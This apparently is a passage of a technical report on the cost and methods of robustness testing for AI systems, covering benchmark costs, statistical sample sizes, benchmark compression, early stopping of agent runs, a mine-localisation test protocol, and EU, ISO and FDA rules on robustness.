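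GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20% less per token than its predecessor, but about six times as much as GPT-5 did for this task in 2025. The actual difference in cost depends on how many tokens each model uses. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better results with fewer output tokens, which would lower the cost further.

In *Video2World* (2026), nine agents each attempted 222 tasks that involved building interactive simulations from videos. The model calls cost about $9,700 in total. The agents took 1,044 hours, and scoring used 286 hours on graphics processors. Each attempt averaged about $4.85 and half an hour of agent time. Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 each cost about $14 per attempt, so running either one through this benchmark 50 times would cost about $155,000. The estimate of $222,000 for nine benchmarks is therefore probably too low for the most expensive current models.

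### Who can afford the tests

A $222,000 stress test would add less than half a per cent to what a company spends on training a leading model, which the coalition puts at $50 million to $100 million. Many outsiders cannot afford that test. According to the Hugging Face article, academic groups, government AI safety institutes and journalists now run out of money before they reach technical limits. One pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, costs several hundred dollars with a leading model, and *EarlyEval* (2026) notes that many developers cannot afford dozens of passes.

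Some researchers depend on the companies they evaluate. OpenAI and Google donated credits for both Princeton studies, which tested their models. *FutureSim* (2026), which tests how agents adapt as news events unfold, ran the most expensive models through subscriptions at about $220 a month. The researchers estimated that paying by the token might have cost ten times as much. A cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, cost about $50 per run at normal token prices, so a small laboratory could afford 50 runs for about $2,500.

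Anyone who can rent many machines can reduce waiting time more easily, although providers limit how many requests a customer can send at once. Testers with little money can sometimes get a discount by accepting a longer wait. OpenAI charges 40% less for GPT-6.2 Astra if the customer allows up to eight hours for each response. That suits a list of separate questions, but an agent needs each response before it can take the next step, so a 30-call task could take up to ten days.

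Checking the results takes skilled people. When the Princeton team regraded one agent's scientific programming results by hand, its score rose from 77.8% to 95.5%. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, which is why Rabanser and colleagues used only 26. The $222,000 programme would produce about 120,000 rollouts. At five minutes each, checking them all would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. That is too much for a university group, but it could manage a 1% sample, which would take 100 hours.

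Language models can do some of this work. For *LongSearchEval* (2026), a test of long web searches, preparing grading criteria and verifying sources cost about $677 at list prices, and using two model judges with an arbiter cost about $454. People still have to check the model judges, and a shift that causes the agent to make mistakes may also cause the judges to make them.

The main expense in building the test environments is engineers' time. Before the leaderboard's shared software existed, setting up one benchmark could take a person-week, and Kapoor and colleagues report that it now takes hours. The software is free, so small groups benefit as much as large companies. Shifts add work because engineers have to program each one separately for each benchmark. The format changes for airline bookings, for instance, can't be reused for web searches. If each combination took a day, ten shifts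 on nine benchmarks would take 90 working days.

Testers can reuse these environments for later models but must maintain them. During the leaderboard study, OpenAI removed one setting from its interface, which broke several scaffolds. Some providers also replaced a model with another version under the same name without telling users. If performance drops, a tester may therefore also have to rerun the unaltered tasks to learn whether the shift or a new version caused the drop.

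## Testing less: sample sizes, combinations of conditions and shortened benchmarks

When there are too many runs to complete, testers have to leave some out. A score needs a minimum number of examples to be statistically useful, but testers can still combine several conditions in one run, drop questions that add little information, or stop an agent before it finishes. Each of these methods relies on an assumption about the missing results, and a new shift can make that assumption false.

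### How many examples a score needs

If a model's true accuracy is r, its score on N randomly drawn examples has a standard error of √(r(1 − r)/N). Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026), in *TestifAI*, use this formula in a tool for testing image and text classifiers. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times as large. For a subgroup of 109 patients and an accuracy of 70%, it is

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 109) ≈ 0.086,

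or about ±9 points, so the true accuracy could be anywhere from 61% to 79%. Halving the margin takes four times as many patients, and a margin of ±2 points takes about 2,000.

Small samples also tend to lower worst-case scores. Suppose a model is exactly 70% accurate under each of 100 test conditions, and the tester draws 109 new examples for each. By chance alone, the worst of the 100 scores will be about 59% on average. With 2,000 examples per condition, it will be about 67%. A protocol that sets a passing mark for the worst condition therefore has to specify the number of examples too.

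Reusing the same examples across conditions reduces the number needed to measure how much a shift lowers accuracy. Suppose a filter classifies 2,000 emails before and after misspelling, and 100 classifications go from right to wrong while 40 go from wrong to right. Accuracy drops by 3 points, with a margin of error of about ±1.2 points. Two separate samples of 2,000 emails would give a margin of about ±2.8 points at 70% accuracy, and matching the ±1.2 would take roughly six times as many emails.

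These margins rely on an approximation that breaks down near 0% and 100%. By the condition that Arif and colleagues give, it needs more than 21 examples at 70% accuracy and more than 891 at 99%. A test with no failures at all needs a different calculation. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

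p ≈ 3/n.

For a model that solves 300 random variants of a mathematics problem, this gives the earlier limit of 1% on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. *M³-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026), a study of models that answer questions about pictures, reports a slightly more cautious limit in a similar case. Two annotators found that 300 altered questions had all kept their meaning, and the paper puts the share that do so at 98.7% or more. This allows 1.3% failures instead of 1% because the paper uses a two-sided interval.

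To pass, the spam filter could block at most one in 1,000 legitimate emails. Showing that a filter meets this limit would take 3,000 legitimate emails without an error. A filter that blocks one in 2,000, half the limit, would pass this test only 22% of the time. With 10,000 legitimate emails, the tester could allow up to four errors at the same level of confidence, and this filter would pass 44% of the time.

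The 3/n rule, like a held-out score, applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled. If a model makes no errors on 3,000 English emails, the rule gives no limit on its error rate for Portuguese ones. The trials also have to be independent, so 100 misspelled copies of each of 30 emails don't count as 3,000 trials.

### Testing pairs instead of every combination

If ten features of an email can each have four levels, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. Testing each one on 10,000 emails would take 10.5 billion predictions, which would cost about $105,000 at the lower of the spam filter's two rates and $105 million at the higher.

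Combinatorial testing replaces the full set of combinations with a covering array, a list of runs in which every pair of levels from any two features occurs at least once. The following array covers three two-level features in four runs instead of eight.

| Run | Misspellings | Long signature | Sent at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

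Any two columns contain all four combinations of "yes" and "no". But no run has all three alterations, so if the filter fails only on misspelled emails with long signatures sent at night, these four runs will miss the failure.

Ten features at four levels have 720 pairs of levels to cover, and each run covers 45. The US standards institute NIST says the smallest possible size of such an array is generally unknown. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Meagher, Naserasr and colleagues, 2019) gives proven minimum sizes for four levels of 19 runs for six features and 21 for seven, so ten features need at least 21. A standard algebraic design handles up to 21 features in 64 runs, so 64 runs are enough for ten. In the spam filter example, 64 runs would take only 640,000 predictions and cost $6.40 or $6,400.

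Pairwise testing assumes that most failures involve only one or two features. Larger arrays can cover every combination of three or four, but they need more runs. Pairwise tests can also do worse than the same number of random tests, as Kuhn, Kacker and Lei found when they looked for deadlocks in a simulated computer network. Some researchers have applied the idea to a model's neurons instead of its inputs, but *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) warns that this can take a lot of computation for large models.

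Wan and Wang measured what pairwise testing misses in machine learning models. They took 1,500 questions about photographs, five ways of altering the image and five ways of altering the text, each at four levels. They ran all 400 image-text combinations on four models, along with the original questions and the 40 single alterations, which produced 2.6 million answers. The complete results let them check what any smaller set of tests would have found.

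For the two Qwen models, 26% to 29% of the questions that passed every test with one alteration failed under at least one combination. One model correctly answered "Black" when either the photograph was slightly blurred or some letters in the question were garbled, but answered "Brown" when both happened together. That question also passed all 25 combinations at maximum strength, so testing only at that strength would have missed the problem.

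A pairwise array of 25 runs found 53% to 57% of the affected questions, while the 25 combinations at maximum strength found 65% to 68%. The array did worse partly because the researchers treated the kind of image alteration, its level, the kind of text alteration and its level as four separate features. A failure that needs light blur and moderately garbled letters depends on all four, and a pairwise array isn't guaranteed to include that combination. If the 20 altered images and 20 altered texts were the levels of two features, pairwise coverage would require all 400 runs.

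Fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests failed on questions that had passed every single-alteration test, so a user who meets one random combination would rarely notice the missed failures. They matter much more to a user who needs the same question to work under every combination. Some of the failures may not be genuine, since about 10% disappeared when Wan and Wang reran those tests.

Arif and colleagues use tests with fewer alterations to predict the results of tests with more. With three alterations at six levels each, including zero, TestifAI runs the 90 tests that involve one or two alterations and predicts the results of the 125 that involve all three. If the alterations acted independently, it could multiply the accuracies under each one. Accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% would then give 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% under all three.

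However, multiplying the accuracies measured under each alteration can give a badly wrong estimate. If a model is 90% accurate on unaltered images and three alterations have no effect, its true accuracy under all three is still 90%, but the product is 73%. TestifAI therefore trains a random forest on the results of the smaller tests. On five classification tasks, its error in estimating average robustness was below 7%, and it needed 60% to 80% fewer predictions. This result provides less assurance about the worst combination, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

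### Choosing questions that represent the rest

Benchmark compression reduces the number of questions a model has to answer. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on compressing language model benchmarks. It reports that on widely used benchmarks, such as the mathematics test GSM8K, fewer than 20% of the questions can give results close to those from the full set.

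A benchmark can be shortened because many of its questions test the same ability. A typical method starts with a table showing which questions earlier models answered correctly, then groups questions with similar patterns of right and wrong answers. It picks one question from each group and weights it by the size of the group. Real methods use many groups, but suppose a 1,000-question benchmark had just three, of 600, 300 and 100 questions. A new model that answered the first two chosen questions correctly and the third incorrectly would get an estimated score of 90%.

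Other methods use item response theory, which comes from educational testing. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. For a given a, a question is most informative when P is close to one half, since almost every model gets an easy question right. An adaptive test updates its estimate of θ after each answer and picks the next question accordingly. Once θ is known, the formula predicts the score on all the questions that the model never attempted.

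These predictions can be wrong for a new model. One safeguard is to run some randomly chosen questions and correct for the error found there:

estimated score = average prediction on all questions + average (actual − predicted) on the random sample.

If the predictions average 80% over the whole benchmark, but the random sample has a predicted score of 82% and an actual score of 77%, the estimate is lowered by the 5-point difference to 75%. Under suitable sampling conditions, poor predictions make the corrected estimate less precise but don't invalidate it.

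A shorter test may still cost more overall. For K models, Ling and colleagues write the total cost as

C = C_build + C_refresh + Σ C_run,k, summed over k = 1 to K,

where C_build is the cost of constructing the short test, C_refresh the cost of updating it and C_run,k the cost of testing model k. Suppose a full run costs $4,400, the average for the agent benchmarks above, and a short version costs a tenth of that. If building it requires full runs of 20 earlier models, C_build is $88,000. Each new model then saves $3,960, so the short test pays for itself only with the 23rd model. Adding five recent models later would cost another $22,000, or the savings from almost six tests.

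Public results can make the first step nearly free. But public leaderboards mostly list results on standard questions, so a stress tester may have to pay to run the earlier models on the altered questions.

Compressing a benchmark saves the least when two models have similar scores, because telling them apart may take almost the entire benchmark. Ling and colleagues find no compression ratio that is safe for every benchmark, and note that simple random sampling can compete with more complicated methods.

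### When savings change the conclusion

*Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation* (El Kady, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) compares full evaluations with several ways of saving computation. The researchers tested three open models on two benchmarks of social bias, one with 2,000 text questions and the other with 1,998 questions about images. Besides shortening the benchmarks, they tried processing more questions at once (larger batches) and storing the models' parameters with fewer bits. The table shows the range across the six model-benchmark pairs.

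| Change to the evaluation | Energy used (full evaluation = 1) | Change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | 0.22 to 1.15 | −0.35 to +0.25 |
| 8-bit parameters | 1.79 to 4.26 | −0.75 to +0.40 |
| 4-bit parameters | 0.83 to 1.14 | −7.05 to +1.10 |
| Half the questions | 0.50 to 0.52 | −0.32 to +1.28 |

Storing parameters in 8 bits saved no energy on this hardware, and storing them in 4 bits saved little and changed the results the most. A 4-bit version is in effect a different model, so its score is a poor substitute for the score of the 16-bit version that users will receive.

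Overall accuracy also did not show which questions the changes affected. Half of the text questions contain enough information to answer, and half are deliberately ambiguous. With 4-bit parameters, the Gemma model lost 14.4 points on the unambiguous questions and gained 0.3 on the ambiguous ones, so its overall accuracy fell by 7.05 points. Qwen2.5 gained 0.2 points on the unambiguous questions and lost 9.1 on the ambiguous ones, so its overall accuracy fell by 4.45 points.

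Cutting the benchmarks to about an eighth of their size made the results depend much more on which questions remained than halving them did. El Kady and colleagues compared five selections of questions at each size. For Qwen3-VL on the image questions, the standard deviation of accuracy between selections rose from 0.8 points at half size to 2.9 at an eighth. Variation was higher at the smaller size in all 18 comparisons across models, benchmarks and measures. The selections overlapped, so these figures don't measure the full sampling error.

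Shortening a benchmark leaves too few questions in its subgroups before it leaves too few overall. The full text benchmark has about 180 questions for each of its 11 categories, such as age or religion. Cutting it to an eighth leaves about 23 per category, so one changed answer moves a category's score by more than four points.

### Stopping agents early

Testers can also save computation by stopping an agent's rollout early. *EarlyEval* uses two small classifiers, trained on past rollouts, to predict the outcome while the agent is still working. One predicts success and the other failure, using signals such as repeated actions, error messages and the time since the last edit. If either classifier's confidence exceeds a chosen threshold, the software stops the agent and records the predicted outcome.

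In one example, an agent took 45 steps to fix a software bug but made its only change to the source code at step 23. The remaining steps were mostly checks. If each step adds the same amount of text to the agent's history, stopping after step 23 would save about 73% of the input tokens, because later calls have longer inputs. For the same reason, *EarlyEval* generally saves a larger share of input tokens than of steps.

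The developers tested the method on more than 21,000 rollouts from three benchmarks, each time leaving out the agent they were evaluating. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, they also removed every training example that shared the agent's model or, in a second experiment, its scaffold. The table's last column is the average difference between an agent's estimated and actual success rates.

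| Benchmark | New to the classifiers | Steps saved | Input tokens saved | Error in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Model | 26% | 33% | 1.1 points |
| Toolathlon (use of many tools) | Model | 23% | 44% | 0.9 points |
| TerminalBench | Model | 25% | 43% | 2.1 points |
| TerminalBench | Scaffold | 18% | 29% | 2.0 points |

On SWE-bench Verified, the software stopped about 35% of the rollouts and correctly predicted the outcomes of 95% of those. The agent rankings stayed close to the real ones, with rank correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. On the other two benchmarks, the developers based the rankings only on the failure classifier because the success classifier was less reliable.

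Savings like those on SWE-bench Verified would cut the cost of the hypothetical $222,000 stress test by roughly $65,000 to $73,000. But an average error of one or two points could hide a small loss of robustness, and errors for individual agents can be larger. *EarlyEval* underestimated one leading agent's success rate on TerminalBench by 4.6 points. Its developers recommend using it to compare versions during development and using full runs for published scores.

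### Past models and new shifts

The shortcuts that learn from earlier results all assume that the next test will resemble the previous ones, and they can do worse when it doesn't. In the TerminalBench experiments, with the threshold at 0.85 in both cases, *EarlyEval* saved 35% of steps when the model was new and 18% when the scaffold was new. Of the successes it predicted, 82% were real with a new model and 69% with a new scaffold. A new scaffold changes the order and rhythm of an agent's steps, which the classifiers depend on most.

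Wan and Wang used the failures of other models to decide which of the 400 combinations to try first. On new photographs, 25 runs in this order revealed about 80% of the affected questions, far more than the pairwise array did. However, the alterations were the same as before, and learning the order required complete results from other models.

Ling and colleagues warn that newer and more capable models may respond differently to the selected questions. Altering the questions, for example with misspellings, may also make the short test unreliable. Misspellings may affect long questions more than short ones. The stored difficulties would then be wrong by different amounts, and a short question could no longer represent a group that contains long ones. If misspellings instead made every question harder by the same amount, the effect in item response theory would be the same as lowering the model's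 ability θ, and the short test would still work.

*EarlyEval* could have a similar problem in a test that injects faults into an agent's tools. Repeated errors are a sign of failure in ordinary rollouts, so an agent that can recover from them may look as if it is failing. The software could then stop the agent just before it shows the recovery that the test is meant to measure.

Testers can check for this by running a random sample of complete tests under each new shift. If they only need the average score, they can then use the correction formula above to correct the estimate. About 2,000 random questions would give a margin of ±2 points at 70% accuracy without relying on past models, so compression is mainly useful for benchmarks much larger than that or for tasks that cost dollars each.

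### Testing the shift that has occurred

The worst-case method for hospital models searches for harmful shifts in advance, whereas Leest and colleagues recreate one that has already occurred. Their main example is a music streaming service whose model predicts which customers will cancel. The service has to wait 37 days to learn whether a prediction was right, but it can tell immediately that customers' recorded listening has dropped.

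The drop could mean that customers are listening less, which makes them more likely to cancel. Or a fault in the company's software may have replaced some customers' listening figures with zeros, though their behaviour hasn't changed. The model receives similar inputs in both cases, but its accuracy may differ.

The method handles both causes together:

1. Record how the software produces each input, for example whether it found a customer's listening history and how old the data were.
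2. Compare these records with those from an earlier period whose outcomes are known, and identify what has changed.
3. Introduce the same faults into the earlier data.
4. Reweight the earlier customers to match the current ones, using only inputs that the faults haven't affected.
5. Run the model on the result and score it against the known outcomes.

Suppose the software now fails to find the listening history of 20% of customers, and the share of German customers has risen from 50% to 75%. The tester sets listening to zero for a random 20% of the earlier customers, then weights each German customer by 0.75/0.50 = 1.5 and everyone else by 0.25/0.50 = 0.5. The tester can also repeat the calculation without the fault to estimate how much accuracy a repair would restore.

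Assuming the wrong cause for a shift can produce worse estimates than ignoring the shift. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score, a measure between 0 and 1 that combines the share of cancellations caught with the share of warnings that were correct. The last two columns show results for existing methods that each assume a single cause.

| What really changed | Assume no effect | Assume customers changed | Assume records changed |
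|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Leest and colleagues tested the combined method on 12 public datasets and three further prediction problems, with simulated faults added to real data. The method usually gave the smallest error. For customer cancellations with missing data, its average error in F1 was 6.8 points, compared with 9.9 for reweighting alone and 11.2 for assuming no effect. But for loan defaults with missing data, assuming no effect gave a smaller error than the combined method, at 2.9 points compared with 3.4.

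The tests take only a few passes over old data, so they need very little computation. Most of the effort is engineering work, because somebody has to record how each input was produced and write a procedure to reproduce each type of fault. The results show the company which repairs matter. In one simulated week, correcting a faulty list of payment types would have helped most, while fixing the software's failure to find many customers' profiles would have helped little.

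In the experiments, every cause the researchers gave the method was correct. When four faults occurred together and the researchers specified only some of them, the method's estimates improved with each additional fault they specified. They did not test what happens when an engineer names the wrong cause. All the data were in tables, and the software that produced them was simpler than many companies' systems.

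Even a complete list of faults is not enough under concept shift, because reweighting assumes that customers with the same unaffected inputs still behave as they did before. In the eighth week of the streaming example, the cancellation rate nearly doubled and the model's performance dropped sharply. The drop was unrelated to the simulated faults. Leest and colleagues could not establish its cause, and their estimate did not reflect it.

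## Attempts at a shared protocol: an industrial system, laws and technical standards

More efficient testing still leaves developers to decide which shifts to test and what score is good enough. Several groups have tried to settle these questions in writing. The official texts published so far tell developers to make their systems robust, and some tell them to justify their tests, but none specifies a list of shifts, their severity or a passing score. A university team wrote the most complete protocol, but it covers only one system, which locates people in mines.

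### A protocol for locating people underground

In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026), Platte, Thomanek and colleagues trained neural networks to recognise places in two German mines using a smartphone's magnetic sensor. Satellite signals don't reach underground, but ore veins distort the Earth's magnetic field slightly differently from place to place. The network uses a few seconds of readings from someone walking through the mine to predict their section of the route and walking direction. In the first mine, a historic silver mine, the possible answers were 95 locations, most of them sections about 25 metres long.

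The protocol has four stages of increasing difficulty:

1. Split the recordings at random into training and test data.
2. Test on a phone that contributed no training data.
3. Test on a person who contributed no training data, again with a new phone.
4. Test the unchanged models on recordings made years later. In the silver mine the gap was 34 months, and the phone model had not existed at the time of training.

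The random split is easier than a proper held-out test because the software cuts each recording into overlapping windows. If a window has 700 readings and the next one starts one reading later, the two share 699 readings, so most test windows have near copies in the training data. Platte and colleagues report the random-split score only as an upper bound and don't base any decisions on it.

For the other stages, they measure the average precision over all K locations:

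P = (1/K) Σ TPₖ / (TPₖ + FPₖ),

where TPₖ is the number of times the model correctly names location k and FPₖ the number of times it names k wrongly. They chose precision because a wrong location could send somebody the wrong way. Random guessing scores 1/K on average.

To pass, a design has to score well even when training goes badly. The developer trains it many times with the same settings and finds the 5% quantile, the score that 95% of the runs exceed. This score has to be greater than k/K, where k is a whole number that depends on the application. Platte and colleagues tried k = 5 and k = 10.

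Stage 4 has an extra rule because only 42 of the 95 locations were accessible on the return visit. A model guessing at random would predict one of the other 53 locations 56% of the time. The protocol requires 95% of the training runs to stay below half that rate, 28%.

One design shows why the team doesn't use the mean. In 34 of its 77 training runs, the network collapsed and predicted the same location every time. The mean precision was still 0.325, about 30 times the chance level, so the design would have passed a test based on the mean. But the 5% quantile of precision was only 3% of the chance level.

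The rule also determines how many runs a developer needs. The chance that all n runs land above the true 5% quantile is 0.95ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 59, so with 59 runs the worst score is a lower limit on the quantile with 95% confidence. The 5% quantile can still miss rarer failures. In another design, it didn't reveal that 8 of 282 runs scored about 0.7 while the rest scored about 0.94.

### Results in the two mines

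Platte and colleagues trained the designs in the table repeatedly, except in the last row, where they had no repeats and instead used 144 versions with different settings.

| Mine and test | Training runs | Median precision | 5% quantile | Passing mark (k = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver mine, new phone | 299 | 0.953 | 0.949 | 0.105 |
| Silver mine, new phone and person | 71 | 0.666 | 0.654 | 0.105 |
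| Silver mine, new phone and person, 34 months later | 71 | 0.430 | 0.416 | 0.238 |
| Uranium mine, new phone | 78 | 0.648 | 0.640 | 0.250 |
| Uranium mine, new phone and person | 144 | 0.465 | 0.392 | 0.250 |

Every row passes, but the pass mark is lenient. After 34 months, the average precision per location was below one half, which seems poor for guiding a rescue team. The pass mark also falls as the number of locations grows, so with 1,000 locations and k = 10, a precision just above 1% would pass. The team applied its criteria to results it already had, so it did not have to choose k before knowing the scores.

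The comparison between stages is more informative than the verdicts. For 112 matched groups of settings, median precision was 0.992 on the random split, 0.797 with a new phone and 0.532 with a new person. With one type of input that never worked left out, the settings' ranking on the random split had almost no correlation with their ranking on either shifted test. A developer who chose settings by the random split would have learned almost nothing about which ones suit a new phone.

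Platte and colleagues also show that a raw drop in precision can mislead. For the best type of input, median precision seemed to fall by 47 points over the 34 months. Half of that drop (23.5 points) arose because 53 locations were inaccessible and so scored zero. Somebody had also removed the markers from the first visit, and the team could not put them back in exactly the same places. When the team allowed for this by accepting neighbouring sections as correct, another 21.4 points of the drop disappeared. But random guessing also scores higher under this looser rule, so the team concludes only that real changes in the magnetic patterns account for at most about 23 points.

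### What other systems could reuse

Other developers could copy the order of the stages, the repeated training and the rule about the weakest runs for any system whose devices, staff and surroundings change over time. Because the shifts are natural, developers also don't have to choose a severity, a choice that caused problems in the tests with simulated scanners.

The passing mark doesn't transfer well. In a hospital where 2.1% of patients have sepsis, about 2.1% of random alerts would be correct. At k = 10, a sepsis model would pass if 21% of its alerts were correct, however many cases it missed. The rule that accepts neighbouring sections only makes sense for categories that have neighbours, and the rule about missing locations only matters if categories can disappear.

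Computation would be a minor expense. The 59 training runs take about 22 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 3,237 hours for the whole study. At $2.50 an hour, the rate assumed earlier for an H100, they would cost about $55. The recordings are harder to get than the computing time. No developer will wait 34 months before releasing a product, so in practice the fourth stage would monitor a system already in use.

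The study also covered few people and places. Two people made the recordings in each mine, and the later test had only two walks. Resampling the 42 accessible locations gave a 95% interval of 0.35 to 0.51 for the third row of the table, far wider than the variation between training runs. Adding locations would therefore have improved the estimate more than repeating the training.

A shared protocol would need to cover record-keeping as well as the tests. The logs omitted the random seeds and didn't record which phone or person was held out in each uranium mine test. Two analysis files also multiplied some scores by 0.8 or 0.7 with no stated reason, and the team had to find and reverse this.

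### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has strict rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components of products. Article 15 requires these systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the systems or their environment.

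Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no numerical thresholds and doesn't mention dataset shift by name. One company could test a hiring model on misspelled applications, another could test on applications from a different country, and both could argue that their model was appropriately robust. Providers have to declare accuracy levels and the metrics they used, but they choose the metrics. The law leaves the technical details for later and requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

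*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. Platte and colleagues suggest that results like theirs could serve as evidence under the Act. The Act also requires testing against defined metrics and thresholds, and monitoring after release. Platte and colleagues don't offer a legal assessment, however, and a regulator could reasonably ask why ten times chance is "appropriate".

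These obligations don't apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law the EU published in July 2026, postponed them. According to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research note updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act itself and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay.

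### The European standards

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Regulators presume that a system meeting it also meets the corresponding part of the law. Such a standard could define "appropriate" in terms of particular tests and scores.

The Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023. CEN and CENELEC, the two organisations responsible, missed deadlines in April and August 2025. That October, they announced an "exceptional and temporary measure" to speed up the work (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). A year later, according to the European Parliament note, one harmonised standard had been published. It covers quality management, meaning how a company organises its work, and sets no robustness test for models.

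The committee seems to have split a draft standard on accuracy and robustness in two. The original draft, "Accuracy and robustness", was part 2 of the EN 18229 series. Its comment period closed on 6 January 2026, according to ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), a page from the Serbian standards institute. By July, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité, listed part 2 as a standard on transparency. The German standards body's page, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, now lists accuracy as part 4 and robustness as part 5, and gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for both projects.

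The contents of part 5 could still change. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the accuracy part as not specific to any sector. If the robustness part is equally general, it can't specify shifts involving hospital scanners or misspelled emails, and developers will probably have to choose and justify the shifts they test.

Outsiders have had trouble following the drafting of the EU's AI standards. In November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

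### ISO/IEC 24029

The international standards organisations ISO and IEC have a series on the robustness of neural networks. In part 1, a technical report, ISO (2021) surveyed existing methods. In part 2, ISO (2023) explained how to use formal methods, which prove mathematically that a network has some property, for example that no change to the input below a certain size can alter its answer. Neither part lists tests that a model has to pass.

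Part 3 covers statistical testing and is the closest of the three to a stress-test protocol. It was still a draft when ISO members finished voting on it on 28 April 2026, and ISO has since listed it as under development. The text, from ISO (2025), requires a developer to:

- describe the domain in which the system will operate;
- document the robustness objectives and how to measure them;
- set a threshold before the test and justify it;
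- test each disturbance separately where possible, then test meaningful combinations;
- keep collecting data after release and check the system against the same thresholds.

The draft also says that developers should describe and justify the type, variability and intensity of the disturbances. It doesn't specify any of these itself, and it states that the ways of specifying the circumstances can't all be listed because they depend on how the system is used. Its examples include typing errors for text systems, weather for cameras and Austrian speech for a system built for German speakers from Germany, but a developer could meet every requirement without using any of them.

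Setting thresholds in advance would prevent the problem in the mine study, where the team chose k afterwards. However, the draft lets a developer postpone setting the threshold from the planning stage to the development stage and base it on measured baseline performance. The developer could therefore find out roughly how its model performs before deciding what counts as a pass.

One of the passing rules can also favor the model that is less accurate under shift, because it counts a system as robust if its performance drops by less than the threshold. With a threshold of 10 points, Taori and colleagues' model A (75% accurate under shift, down 5 points) would pass and their model B (76%, down 14 points) would fail. A minimum score under shift would avoid this, and the draft doesn't prevent developers from adding one.

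The ISO draft does recommend checking that a network still meets the thresholds after it moves to different hardware, which can change the precision of its arithmetic. Many research benchmarks skip this step. Some of El Kady and colleagues' 4-bit models lost accuracy on only one kind of question, which shows why the check matters.

### US guidance on medical devices

The main US document on testing AI medical devices is the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft marked "Not for Implementation" that contains only non-binding recommendations. It calls for evidence from manufacturers of how a device performs, including in relevant subgroups of patients, but sets no general list of shifts or minimum score. An FDA agenda placed the final version on its "B-list" of lower-priority topics. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026)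 reported in October that the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year again include AI guidance.

A related FDA guidance document, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is final and covers devices whose makers expect to change the model after approval. The manufacturer describes in advance the planned changes, the tests it will run and the results it will accept. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This addresses the problem that a stress-test result no longer applies after retraining. The manufacturer still proposes the tests and passing marks, but an FDA reviewer can reject them, which neither ISO nor the creators of a research benchmark can do.

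The FDA has so far only asked questions about newer models. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and invited comments on how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026).

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Who chooses the shifts and severities | Passing mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 15 | Law, high-risk rules start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Provider | "Appropriate" level |
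| EN 18229-5 | In development | Not settled | Not settled |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Draft | Developer, with reasons | Developer sets it before the test |
| FDA guidance on AI devices | Draft | Manufacturer, subject to FDA review | No general mark |
| FDA guidance on planned changes | Final | Manufacturer, subject to FDA review | Manufacturer proposes it in the plan |

### WILDS and DomainBed as informal standards

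Researchers have had common tests for longer than regulators have. Koh and colleagues' WILDS collection contains ten datasets, each with a fixed training and test split, a fixed metric, a standard model and a set number of training runs. For Camelyon17, which consists of breast cancer images from several hospitals, the number is ten because the results vary so much.

Under these common conditions, methods designed to cope with shift often did no better than ordinary training. On the new hospital in Camelyon17, ordinary training averaged 70.3% accuracy, and three of these methods averaged 68.4%, 64.2% and 59.5%. The standard deviation between runs was six to eight points. With ten runs each, only the third method was clearly different from ordinary training, with lower accuracy.

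*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced the DomainBed software because papers on handling new domains used different datasets, networks and rules for selecting models. Each of its seven datasets has several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same objects. A researcher trains a model on all the domains but one and tests it on the one left out. For each method, the software tries 20 random combinations of settings and repeats the whole search three times.

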